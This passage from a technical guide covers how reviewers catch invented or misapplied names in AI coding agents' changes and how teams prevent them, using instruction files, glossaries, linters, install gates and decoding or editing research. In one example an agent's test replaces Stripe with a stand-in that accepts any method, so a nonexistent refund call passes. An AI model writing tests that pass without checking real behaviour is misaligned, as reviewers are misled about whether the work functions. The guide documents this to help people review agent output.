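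The invented refund method is easy to believe because Circle, another payments company, has a refund call for its payment intents. The shop has version 14.4.1 of `stripe`, and Debian's *_payment_intent_service.py* is a copy of the relevant file from that version. It contains 11 methods, such as `capture` and `cancel`, plus an asynchronous version of each, and none is called `refund`.

A type checker would miss this mistake. The class defines `__getattr__`, a function that Python calls when code asks for a name the class doesn't have, and type checkers therefore assume that any name might exist. When the line runs, `__getattr__` fails to find `refund` and raises an `AttributeError`. The agent's test passed because it replaced Stripe with a stand-in that accepts every method name. This command asks the real package without contacting Stripe:

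```
python -c "from stripe import StripeClient; print(hasattr(StripeClient('sk_test_x').v1.payment_intents, 'refund'))"
```

It prints `False`. Stripe's *Create a refund* shows that a refund is a separate object linked to the payment, so the corrected call is:

```python
client.v1.refunds.create(
    {"payment_intent": kitbag.order.payment_intent, "amount": kitbag.price}
)
```

According to the same page, Stripe expects `amount` in the smallest unit of the currency, so a price of $19.99 has to be 1999. The change may get this wrong, so the reviewer should check how the shop stores `kitbag.price`.

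The line `warehouse.timeout = 10` has the opposite problem. A type checker reports it because a `requests` session has no such attribute, but Python creates the attribute and raises no error. When the reviewer connects the session to a test server that waits 20 seconds, the reply arrives after 20 seconds with no timeout.

`session.timeout` was a real setting in `requests` until version 1.0, according to a reply in GitHub's *Setting session.timeout doesn't do anything*, where a user of version 2.10.0 had complained that it had stopped working. People make this mistake too, as Tor Project's *Use timeout from the requests' session attribute in the methods* shows. The fix is to delete the line and pass `timeout=10` to each call.

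### When payment companies disagree about a word

Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* describes three stages of a card payment. At authorization, the customer's bank approves the payment and sets the money aside. Capture starts moving the money. At settlement, typically one to three business days later, the money reaches the business's account. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines settlement more generally as the discharge of an obligation under a contract.

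The agent records `settled_at` immediately after capture. If the accountant adds up the payments settled in November, the total will include money that doesn't arrive until December.

A web search could easily lead the reviewer to accept the name. Nexway's *eCommerce Glossary* treats capture and settlement as the same thing. PayPal's developer documentation page *Transaction* uses the variable name `settled_transaction` for a payment that the code has only just submitted for settlement.

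However, PayPal's *Statuses* lists "Submitted for settlement", "Settling" and "Settled" separately. A business can void a payment in the first status but has to refund it in the other two. So the looser usage doesn't justify `settled_at`, even for a shop that uses PayPal.

A reviewer can correct a misapplied term by changing the name or by changing the code to match it. If the accountant needs the settlement date, the service should record it when the money arrives. Here, the rest of the change needs only the time of capture, so the reviewer renames the field.

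`refund_arn` is a better name because it uses an established term. PayPal defines an acquirer reference number, or ARN, as a unique value that helps banks and card companies trace a card transaction. Stripe's *How to trace a refund using reference numbers* uses the term the same way, but explains that the number Stripe provides may instead be one of two other kinds. The agent's code checks `reference_type` before saving the number. Without that check, `refund_arn` would sometimes be a misapplied term.

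### Names from inside the project

Every `buyer` in the change comes from `order.customer`, so the name adds nothing. It could also confuse colleagues, since a buyer in retail is often the employee who chooses stock. But if a parent could pay for a child's order, the service might need separate names for the person who pays and the person who ordered. Tracing where the values come from before merging two names can reveal such a difference.

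A second name can hide duplicated code, as with `Kitbag` and `ParcelGroup`. In *When a Model Renames Things Differently in Each File*, Gabriel reports that an assistant used `currentUser`, `activeUser` and `userCtx` in different files during one large rewrite. Type checks caught a few of the problems, but his team also found differently named functions that did the same job. This is a single report, and it ends by promoting a product. The shop's reviewer finds that `contact(buyer)` repeats the existing `email_customer`, so they delete the new function.

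Nobody can explain `CGW_DAYS`, so the reviewer reads the code that uses it. If an order is still in the warehouse six days after checkout, the service requests payment approval from the customer's bank again. `REAUTHORIZE_AFTER_DAYS` describes that behaviour.

The plain name also makes the number easier to question. Stripe says an authorization usually lasts about seven days, so six days leaves a day to spare. But the table in PayPal's *Statuses* lists a default of eight days for Visa and three for Visa payments that the merchant initiates. The reviewer can now ask whether six days suits every card the shop accepts.

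"Stray" is different because the shop needs a word for the idea. The warehouse staff write "came back, no form" on these parcels, and the refund code has to treat them separately in several places. The reviewer first drafts a definition that covers parcels the customer never asked to return. The code also counts a parcel as stray if the return request has expired, so the glossary entry becomes:

> Stray kitbag: a kitbag that comes back to the warehouse when the customer has no open return request.

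### Keep, define, rename or remove

An established term is worth keeping if independent sources use it with the meaning the code needs and a plainer word would lose some of that meaning. It doesn't matter whether the term sounds invented, as `schwifty` shows.

A local term is worth defining if the idea comes up often in the project, no existing word covers it, and someone can write a one-sentence definition that matches the code. If nobody can write that definition, the team doesn't yet know what the name means, and a glossary entry would present a guess as an agreed meaning.

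Renaming an invented name makes sense if a plain description or one of the project's existing terms would do. This is the usual choice for abbreviations and extra names for things that already have one. It also suits a misapplied term when the code itself is correct.

Removing a false reference also means removing everything that depends on it, such as tests, error handling, comments and setup instructions. For `payment_intents.refund`, that includes the test with the permissive stand-in. If the test stays, it will fail after the correction, and an agent might try to fix the failure by restoring the invented method.

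The replacement also has to do what the original call was meant to do. An agent might change `payment_intents.refund` to `payment_intents.cancel`, which is a real method. But `cancel` is for payments that haven't gone through, and Stripe would reject the request for a customer who has already paid.

### What a rename costs

All three renames in this review are easy because the names exist only in a proposed change. Renaming `settled_at` would be harder if the shop had accepted it a year ago.

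If other companies' programs read the field through the shop's public interface, renaming it would break those programs. The usual solution is to offer both names during a transition, which can be long. Stripe introduced `StripeClient` in version 8 of its Python package, and version 16.1.0, from October 2026, still supports the older way of making calls. According to Requests' *Community Updates*, the `requests` developers gave an internal function a new, public name in 2024, and people who had written their own connection code on top of the package had to update that code.

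Stored data keeps the old name too. Suppose the shop saves its payments as JSON and loads them with Pydantic, a package that checks data against a declared structure. As Pydantic's *Configuration* explains, Pydantic ignores unknown fields by default. If a developer renames the field only in the code and makes it optional, every old payment will load without an error and with no capture time. An alias prevents this:

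```python
class Payment(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(validate_by_name=True, validate_by_alias=True)

    captured_at: datetime | None = Field(default=None, alias="settled_at")
```

With both options set to `True`, the service can read old records that contain `settled_at` and new ones that contain `captured_at`. This is safe only if all the old values are capture times. If some code had correctly stored settlement times in `settled_at`, the alias would mix them with capture times, and someone would have to separate the two first.

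Old log entries keep the old name, so anyone investigating last year's payments has to search for both names. A dashboard that counts `settled_at` events will drop to zero on the day of the change, which could look like a collapse in sales. An alert that depends on the old name may never go off again. It helps to search dashboards and alerts for the old name before renaming, and to record the old name and the date of the change in the glossary.

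Inside the code, replacing text is riskier than using an editor's rename command. If the shop replaces "buyer" with "customer" everywhere, it will also change `supplier.buyer`, the employee who orders stock. A case-sensitive search will miss `BUYER_EMAIL`. A rename command changes only the definition of one variable or function and the places that refer to it, so it leaves `supplier.buyer` alone.

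Rename commands can miss uses of a name in Python, because a program can build the name while it runs or look up a field with text such as `"buyer"`. They may also skip comments, database queries and web page templates. A case-insensitive `git grep` for the old name afterwards finds most of what is left, and somebody can then decide which results to change. A rename in its own commit is easier to review and undo.

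### What to check first when time is short

A reviewer doesn't know in advance which names are sound, so the order of checking has to depend on how much harm each name would do if it were wrong. Among names that could do similar harm, the quickest to check come first, though package names still go before everything else.

The minutes below are illustrative and cover checking, not repairs.

| Order | Name | Harm if wrong | Minutes |
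|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pystripe` | High: installation could run an attacker's code | 3 |
| 2 | `schwifty` | High: the same | 4 |
| 3 | `max_network_retries` | High: customers might pay twice | 1 |
| 4 | `payment_intents.refund` | High: customers don't get refunds | 2 |
| 5 | `settled_at` | High: the accounts include money that hasn't arrived | 12 |
| 6 | `warehouse.timeout` | Medium: the service may wait indefinitely | 3 |
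| 7 | `CGW_DAYS` | Medium: someone changes the number and payments expire | 8 |
| 8 | `refund_arn` | Low: staff give a customer the wrong number | 3 |
| 9 | `buyer` | Low: searches miss some code | 4 |
| 10 | `is_stray` | Low: new colleagues have to ask | 10 |

Checking the full list takes 50 minutes. A reviewer with only 15 minutes could check the first four names in 10, but the remaining 5 would be too few to research `settled_at`.

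Renaming it may be quicker than finding out whether the name is right. The line above calls `capture`, so `captured_at` is accurate whatever "settled" means, and the edit takes about two minutes while the name appears only in the proposed change. That leaves three minutes for `warehouse.timeout`. Renaming would also work for `buyer`, but not for a package or a library feature, because the shop doesn't control those names.

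The last four names would still need attention. The reviewer could ask the agent to replace `CGW_DAYS` with a description of what the number does, then compare the answer with the code. If the change can't wait, the reviewer could at least list the unconfirmed names in the commit message for the next maintainer.

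## How to keep invented names out of new code

Prevention works differently for package names than for technical phrases such as "echo budget", because only packages have registries. The measures below start with a few lines of text that anyone can write and end with changes that require access to the model's internals.

### Instructions to the agent

Coding agents read a project's instruction file at the start of a session. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, and many other agents read `AGENTS.md`. The shop's file could contain these lines:

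```markdown
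## Names
People who read this code later will not see our conversation, so:
- Use the terms in docs/glossary.yml for anything they cover.
- Otherwise, name a thing by what it does, such as resend_limit.
- If the code needs a new term, define it in one sentence at its first
  use, and list it in your final message for a person to approve.
```

This text follows the advice in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* to give the reason for an instruction and to describe what you want instead of what you don't want. The order of the rules also matters. Without the second rule, an agent might coin "echo budget" and carefully define it, even though `resend_limit` would need no definition.

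The sample rule from mcp.directory requires a definition of 12 words or fewer for every "non-dictionary term". Read literally, the rule would not cover "echo budget", because both words are in the dictionary. A safer test is whether a new colleague could look up the whole phrase.

Banning particular words worked badly for the same site. Its writers banned "blast radius", and Claude wrote "impact surface" instead. When they told it only to "write simply", it began explaining "API" to developers. They now ask it to define non-obvious terms and leave familiar ones alone. This is one team's experience, with no counts to support it.

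Claude Code also has output styles, which are files that change its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, Claude Code adds `CLAUDE.md` as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic recommends styles for tone and format, and `CLAUDE.md` for a project's conventions, so a request for short sentences belongs in a style and the shop's rules about names belong in `CLAUDE.md`.

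A custom output style removes Claude Code's built-in software engineering instructions, including those on comments and on verifying work, unless the style file contains `keep-coding-instructions: true`. Output styles also don't apply to ordinary subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, so a subagent could write "echo budget" into a file even if the main agent's style discourages invented names.

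Users report good results, but the evidence is anecdotal. In *Pairing with AI #2* (2026), a programmer describes an output style based on Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English that the aerospace industry developed for maintenance manuals. After a few days, he called the effect on Claude Opus 5 "transformational" and said the invented jargon and rotating synonyms were gone. He used only part of the standard because its 53 writing rules and dictionary of about 900 approved words seemed too heavy.

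He also says that Claude's Fable and Sonnet models don't have the problem. A month earlier, a Reddit user quoted by mcp.directory had said the problem was worst in Sonnet 5 and Fable. Either user may be right about their own projects, but such reports can't show which models need the extra instructions.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, although it publishes those of its consumer apps (Willison, 2026). Another Reddit user says that Claude Code's built-in instructions already include a rule against shorthand. If so, people were complaining about jargon despite that rule, and a second general rule may not add much.

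Anthropic publishes prompting advice for developers. Its suggested wording for Claude Fable 5 tells the model to shorten text by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than by compressing the text into fragments, abbreviations or jargon. That distinction is useful for code comments, where just asking the model to "be brief" could easily produce more terms like `CGW_DAYS`.

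All of these instructions have the same weakness. They make some words more likely and others less likely, but they can't rule anything out.

### A glossary that the agent can read

Telling an agent to use the project's terms works only if someone has written them down. The idea of a shared vocabulary is older than coding agents. In domain-driven design, which builds software around the business it serves, programmers and the people who run the business share a "ubiquitous language". If the warehouse staff say "kitbag", the code has a class called `Kitbag`, so nobody has to translate.

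Brown suggests keeping these terms in a structured file that lists the synonyms the project forbids. An entry for the shop needs four lines:

```yaml
Kitbag:
  definition: The items of one order that travel in one parcel.
  rule: Every kitbag belongs to exactly one order.
  synonyms_disallowed: [ParcelGroup, Bundle, Consignment]
```

An agent can learn what the word means from the definition and compare the rule with the code. Because the last line includes `ParcelGroup`, an agent about to write that name can find it in a text search and learn that `Kitbag` already exists.

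Brown keeps the glossary in a separate file and advises against burying it in `AGENTS.md`. In a line in `AGENTS.md`, he tells the agent to ask before introducing terms from outside the glossary. Because the glossary has its own file, other programs can read it too. For example, a website could show a definition when a customer points at a word.

A glossary can fail in at least three ways. The agent may not open it. A definition may be out of date, in which case the agent will write new code to match the old meaning. Or the agent may add its own entry, giving an invented name such as "echo budget" a definition that no person has approved. A team can prevent this last failure by requiring a named person to approve every change to the file, a rule that GitHub and similar sites can enforce.

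Brown offers no measurements, but a team can test the glossary by giving an agent the same task ten times with it and ten times without it. Someone counts the undefined terms and forbidden synonyms in each set of changes, ideally without knowing which set is which. The time and cost of each attempt are also worth recording, because a long file gives the agent more to read in every session.

### Checks that run automatically

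Automatic checks don't depend on the agent following instructions. They can run on the programmer's computer before each commit, and again on a server before anyone merges the change.

A spelling checker for code, such as cspell, splits identifiers into words and reports any word that isn't in its dictionary. It will catch a misspelling, and perhaps a newly coined single word. An invented name like "echo budget" passes because both words are ordinary English. `CGW_DAYS` also passes, because cspell ignores words shorter than four letters by default.

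A terminology linter works from a list of unwanted words and their replacements. Vale, for example, can check documents and code comments. For identifiers, ast-grep is a better fit, because it searches the structure of the code instead of its plain text. This rule reports any identifier that contains "ParcelGroup" or "parcel_group" and ignores comments:

```yaml
id: use-kitbag
language: python
severity: error
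message: Use Kitbag. See docs/glossary.yml.
rule:
  kind: identifier
  regex: "(?i)parcel_?group"
```

The Reddit user whose agent kept writing "IV" used ast-grep rules like this one. A short script could generate a rule for every forbidden synonym in the shop's glossary, so that people only have to maintain the glossary.

These rules catch only terms that somebody has already seen and rejected. After a rule bans "echo budget", the next agent may write "ripple allowance". If a project uses 5,000 different words, they can form 25 million two-word phrases (5,000 × 5,000), so nobody can list all the bad ones in advance.

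Reversing the rule to report every phrase missing from the older code would catch invented names like "echo budget" but also established terms like "lithium battery". The resulting list would help a reviewer, but requiring code to pass the check before merging would be too strict.

mcp.directory suggests a compromise that uses a second model. When Claude finishes a reply, a hook (a check that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point) sends the reply to a fast model. That model looks for ten listed terms and objects if any of them appears without a plain definition nearby. Claude then has to rewrite the reply, though Claude Code gives up after eight objections in a row. The hook can tell a defined term from an undefined one, but its list is as fixed as ast-grep's. It also depends on a model's judgement of definitions, which Ejaz and colleagues found unreliable.

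**Install gates** are stricter, which is acceptable for packages. The gate is usually a company registry that contains only packages somebody has checked. If an agent runs `pip install` with any other name, the command fails.

An approved list is safer than a check that the package exists, which would accept `react-codeshift` now that Eriksen has registered it.

To screen every package, the company's registry has to be the only source. pip's `--index-url` option replaces PyPI with the company's registry, but `--extra-index-url` adds the company's registry and leaves PyPI in use. An agent can pass either option itself, so a careful company also blocks PyPI on its network.

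A small team can get part of the protection from a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. `npm ci` installs only what the lock file contains, and `pip install --require-hashes` rejects any package without a listed hash. If the team's test server uses these commands, it won't install an unapproved package unless someone changes the lock file, and a reviewer can see that change. But the agent may already have run a plain `pip install` on the programmer's own computer, which the lock file doesn't prevent.

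Approval gates fail when people approve package names without checking them, or get tired of waiting and bypass the gate. They also don't protect against an attacker who takes over a package already on the approved list.

### Defences that need no retraining

The remaining methods are meant to stop a model from inventing the name. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven that work without retraining. The researchers gave eight small open models 1,000 tasks in each of four languages and asked for a list of useful packages. The baseline was ordinary generation, which picks each token at random according to its probability.

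Three of the defences are fairly simple. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Self-refinement has the model criticise and revise its own answer, up to five times. Retrieval searches the registry first and adds five relevant packages to the prompt. The table shows the average share of invented names, with equal weight for each model. (The 24.7% for Python given earlier gives more weight to models that write longer lists.)

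| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

Retrieval helped most in three languages but made results much worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect the problem was the index of npm packages or the way they searched it, so retrieval is worth testing in each language. In the Rust study, models also received relevant crates, with almost no benefit.

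The other four defences adjust the token probabilities in more elaborate ways, and none beat greedy decoding on average. One of them, DoLa, compares the model's early and late layers to try to bring out factual knowledge. It raised the overall rate from 29.7% to 38.0%.

Such comparisons depend on how the researchers count. Correcting for standard-library modules, which aren't on PyPI, lowered the measured Python rates by 6 to 9 percentage points for every method except retrieval, where the difference was 2.8. For Ruby, the difference was about 2 points. The correction can also change which method looks better. On Python, self-refinement had a slightly lower rate than greedy decoding with the correction (19.0% against 19.3%), but a higher one without it (28.4% against 27.4%).

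A model can also get a low rate of invented names by giving useless answers, such as recommending no packages at all. The researchers therefore measured how many of the suggested packages were relevant to the task. Greedy decoding did best on this measure among the methods they compared, and it also reduced the number of invented names.

None of the defences worked well when the prompt contained a false name. When the researchers asked the models to install and use packages that don't exist, between 46.6% and 92.5% of the names produced by ordinary generation were invented. Either retrieval or self-refinement gave the best result in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the rates mostly stayed high. An agent that finds `react-codeshift` in an old instruction file is in a similar position, which is another reason to remove rejected names from such files.

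All eight models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most coding agents, and they couldn't look anything up for themselves. The results are most relevant to people who run small models on their own computers.

### Allowing only real package names

Retrieval makes real names more likely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, go further and make invented names impossible, at least in one place. Their program takes part in the choice of each token:

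1. It reads the model's output as it appears and does nothing until it finds `pip install` in a block of code.
2. From then on, it keeps track of the letters of the package name written so far.
3. For each possible next token, it checks whether adding the token would leave the beginning of at least one name on PyPI. The list had 706,618 names at the time of the experiments.
4. It gives every other token a probability of zero. A space or a new line, which would end the name, is allowed only if the name is already complete.
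5. The model picks from what is left, and the program returns to step 2 until the command ends.

Suppose the list contained only `tabula`, `tabula-py` and `tabulate`, and the model had written `pip install tabula`. With made-up probabilities, the next step would look like this:

| Next token | Probability before | Result if chosen | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-pdf` | 0.50 | No listed name begins this way | 0 |
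| `-py` | 0.30 | `tabula-py` | 0.67 |
| New line | 0.10 | `tabula` | 0.22 |
| `te` | 0.05 | `tabulate` | 0.11 |
| `-reader` | 0.05 | No listed name begins this way | 0 |

The three permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.45, so the program divides each token's probability by 0.45 to make the three add up to one. `tabula-pdf`, which originally had the highest probability, can no longer be chosen.

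PackMonitor checks every token against 700,000 names without searching the whole list. It first turns the list into a tree in which names with the same beginning share a path. Building the tree takes about 4.4 seconds, but loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024. Without it, 8.39% of the packages in DeepSeek-Coder's responses were invented, and 11.6% of the responses contained at least one invented name. With PackMonitor, both figures fell to zero for all five models. The average delay ranged from 0.06 to 0.58 seconds per response.

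The zero shows only that the program works as designed, because the same PyPI list determined which names the model could write and which names counted as real. The packages could still be unsuitable or unsafe. In the example above, the model still has a 22% chance of choosing `tabula`, the wrong package for the shop's PDFs. The list would also include any invented name that an attacker had already registered. Using a company's approved list instead of all of PyPI would keep out the attacker's package, but the model could still choose the wrong package for the task.

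PackMonitor can also lead a model to the wrong package. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes `google-protobuf` when the real package is `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, PackMonitor can only offer real names that begin with `google-`, and its steps don't include going back to the start of the name.

PackMonitor didn't change scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, but those problems ask for short functions, so the model would rarely have had a reason to write an install command. PackMonitor also doesn't yet check `requirements.txt` files or the work of full coding agents. It needs control over the token probabilities, so people who use Claude or ChatGPT can't add it themselves.

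The same approach can work for library features. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier system used static analysis to steer a model away from functions that weren't available at that point in the code. After `requests.`, such a system could allow `post` and rule out `post_json`. In Python, this is harder to do for library features than for packages, for the same reasons that type checkers miss some invented functions.

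### Editing the model

The last option is to change the model so that it is more likely to produce real names without outside help. Ordinary retraining can do this but may damage other skills. When Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on answers without invented packages, its HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

Model editing changes a much smaller part of the model. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a method called BOUND. They first looked for prompts that often led a model to invent packages, and sorted the package names in its answers into real and invented ones. They then measured which of the model's weight matrices, the large tables of numbers used in its calculations, most influenced its preference for the invented names.

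BOUND selects the five most influential matrices and attaches a small trainable addition to each, without changing the original numbers. It trains these additions to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. The additions take up 731 kilobytes on average, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully retrained model.

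The researchers edited three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 prompts at a time, and tested them on prompts not used in training.

| Task | Invented packages before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| List useful packages | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Write `pip install` commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Write code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

The starting rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that had already caused trouble. The benefit shrank as tasks became less like the training task, and it was smallest for writing code, which is what most people use these models for. First-attempt HumanEval scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

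Several older editing methods looked less effective once the researchers checked whether the edited models still named real packages. ROME, for example, cut Llama 3.1's rate of invented packages in install commands to zero, but none of the edited model's answers contained a real package either. BOUND's first aim guards against this. When the researchers removed it, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%.

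An edit also ages. The model learns nothing about packages published afterwards, while PackMonitor needs only a new copy of the list.

### Why ordinary words have no such list

PackMonitor works because there is a complete list of valid package names. A registry controls that list, and nobody can install a package that isn't on it. No organisation has that authority over the words in comments and identifiers. A list of every term programmers used last year would have excluded `Kitbag` when the shop first needed it.

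Simplified Technical English, with about 900 approved words, comes closest to a complete list. Even it lets each company add its own technical names, because no general dictionary could include every part of every aircraft.

A list would also miss misapplied terms, since "hash" and "clique" would both be on it.

A project can still create small lists where it controls all the possible values. Suppose the shop stores the state of each kitbag as text. An agent can write `"echoed"` and nothing will stop it. An enumeration, which is a fixed set of named values, closes that gap:

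```python
from enum import Enum

class KitbagState(Enum):
    PACKED = "packed"
    SENT = "sent"
    STRAY = "stray"
```

If an agent now writes `KitbagState.ECHOED`, a type checker reports an error, and Python raises an `AttributeError` when the line runs. To add a state, the agent has to change the enumeration itself, where a reviewer will see the new word and can ask what it means.
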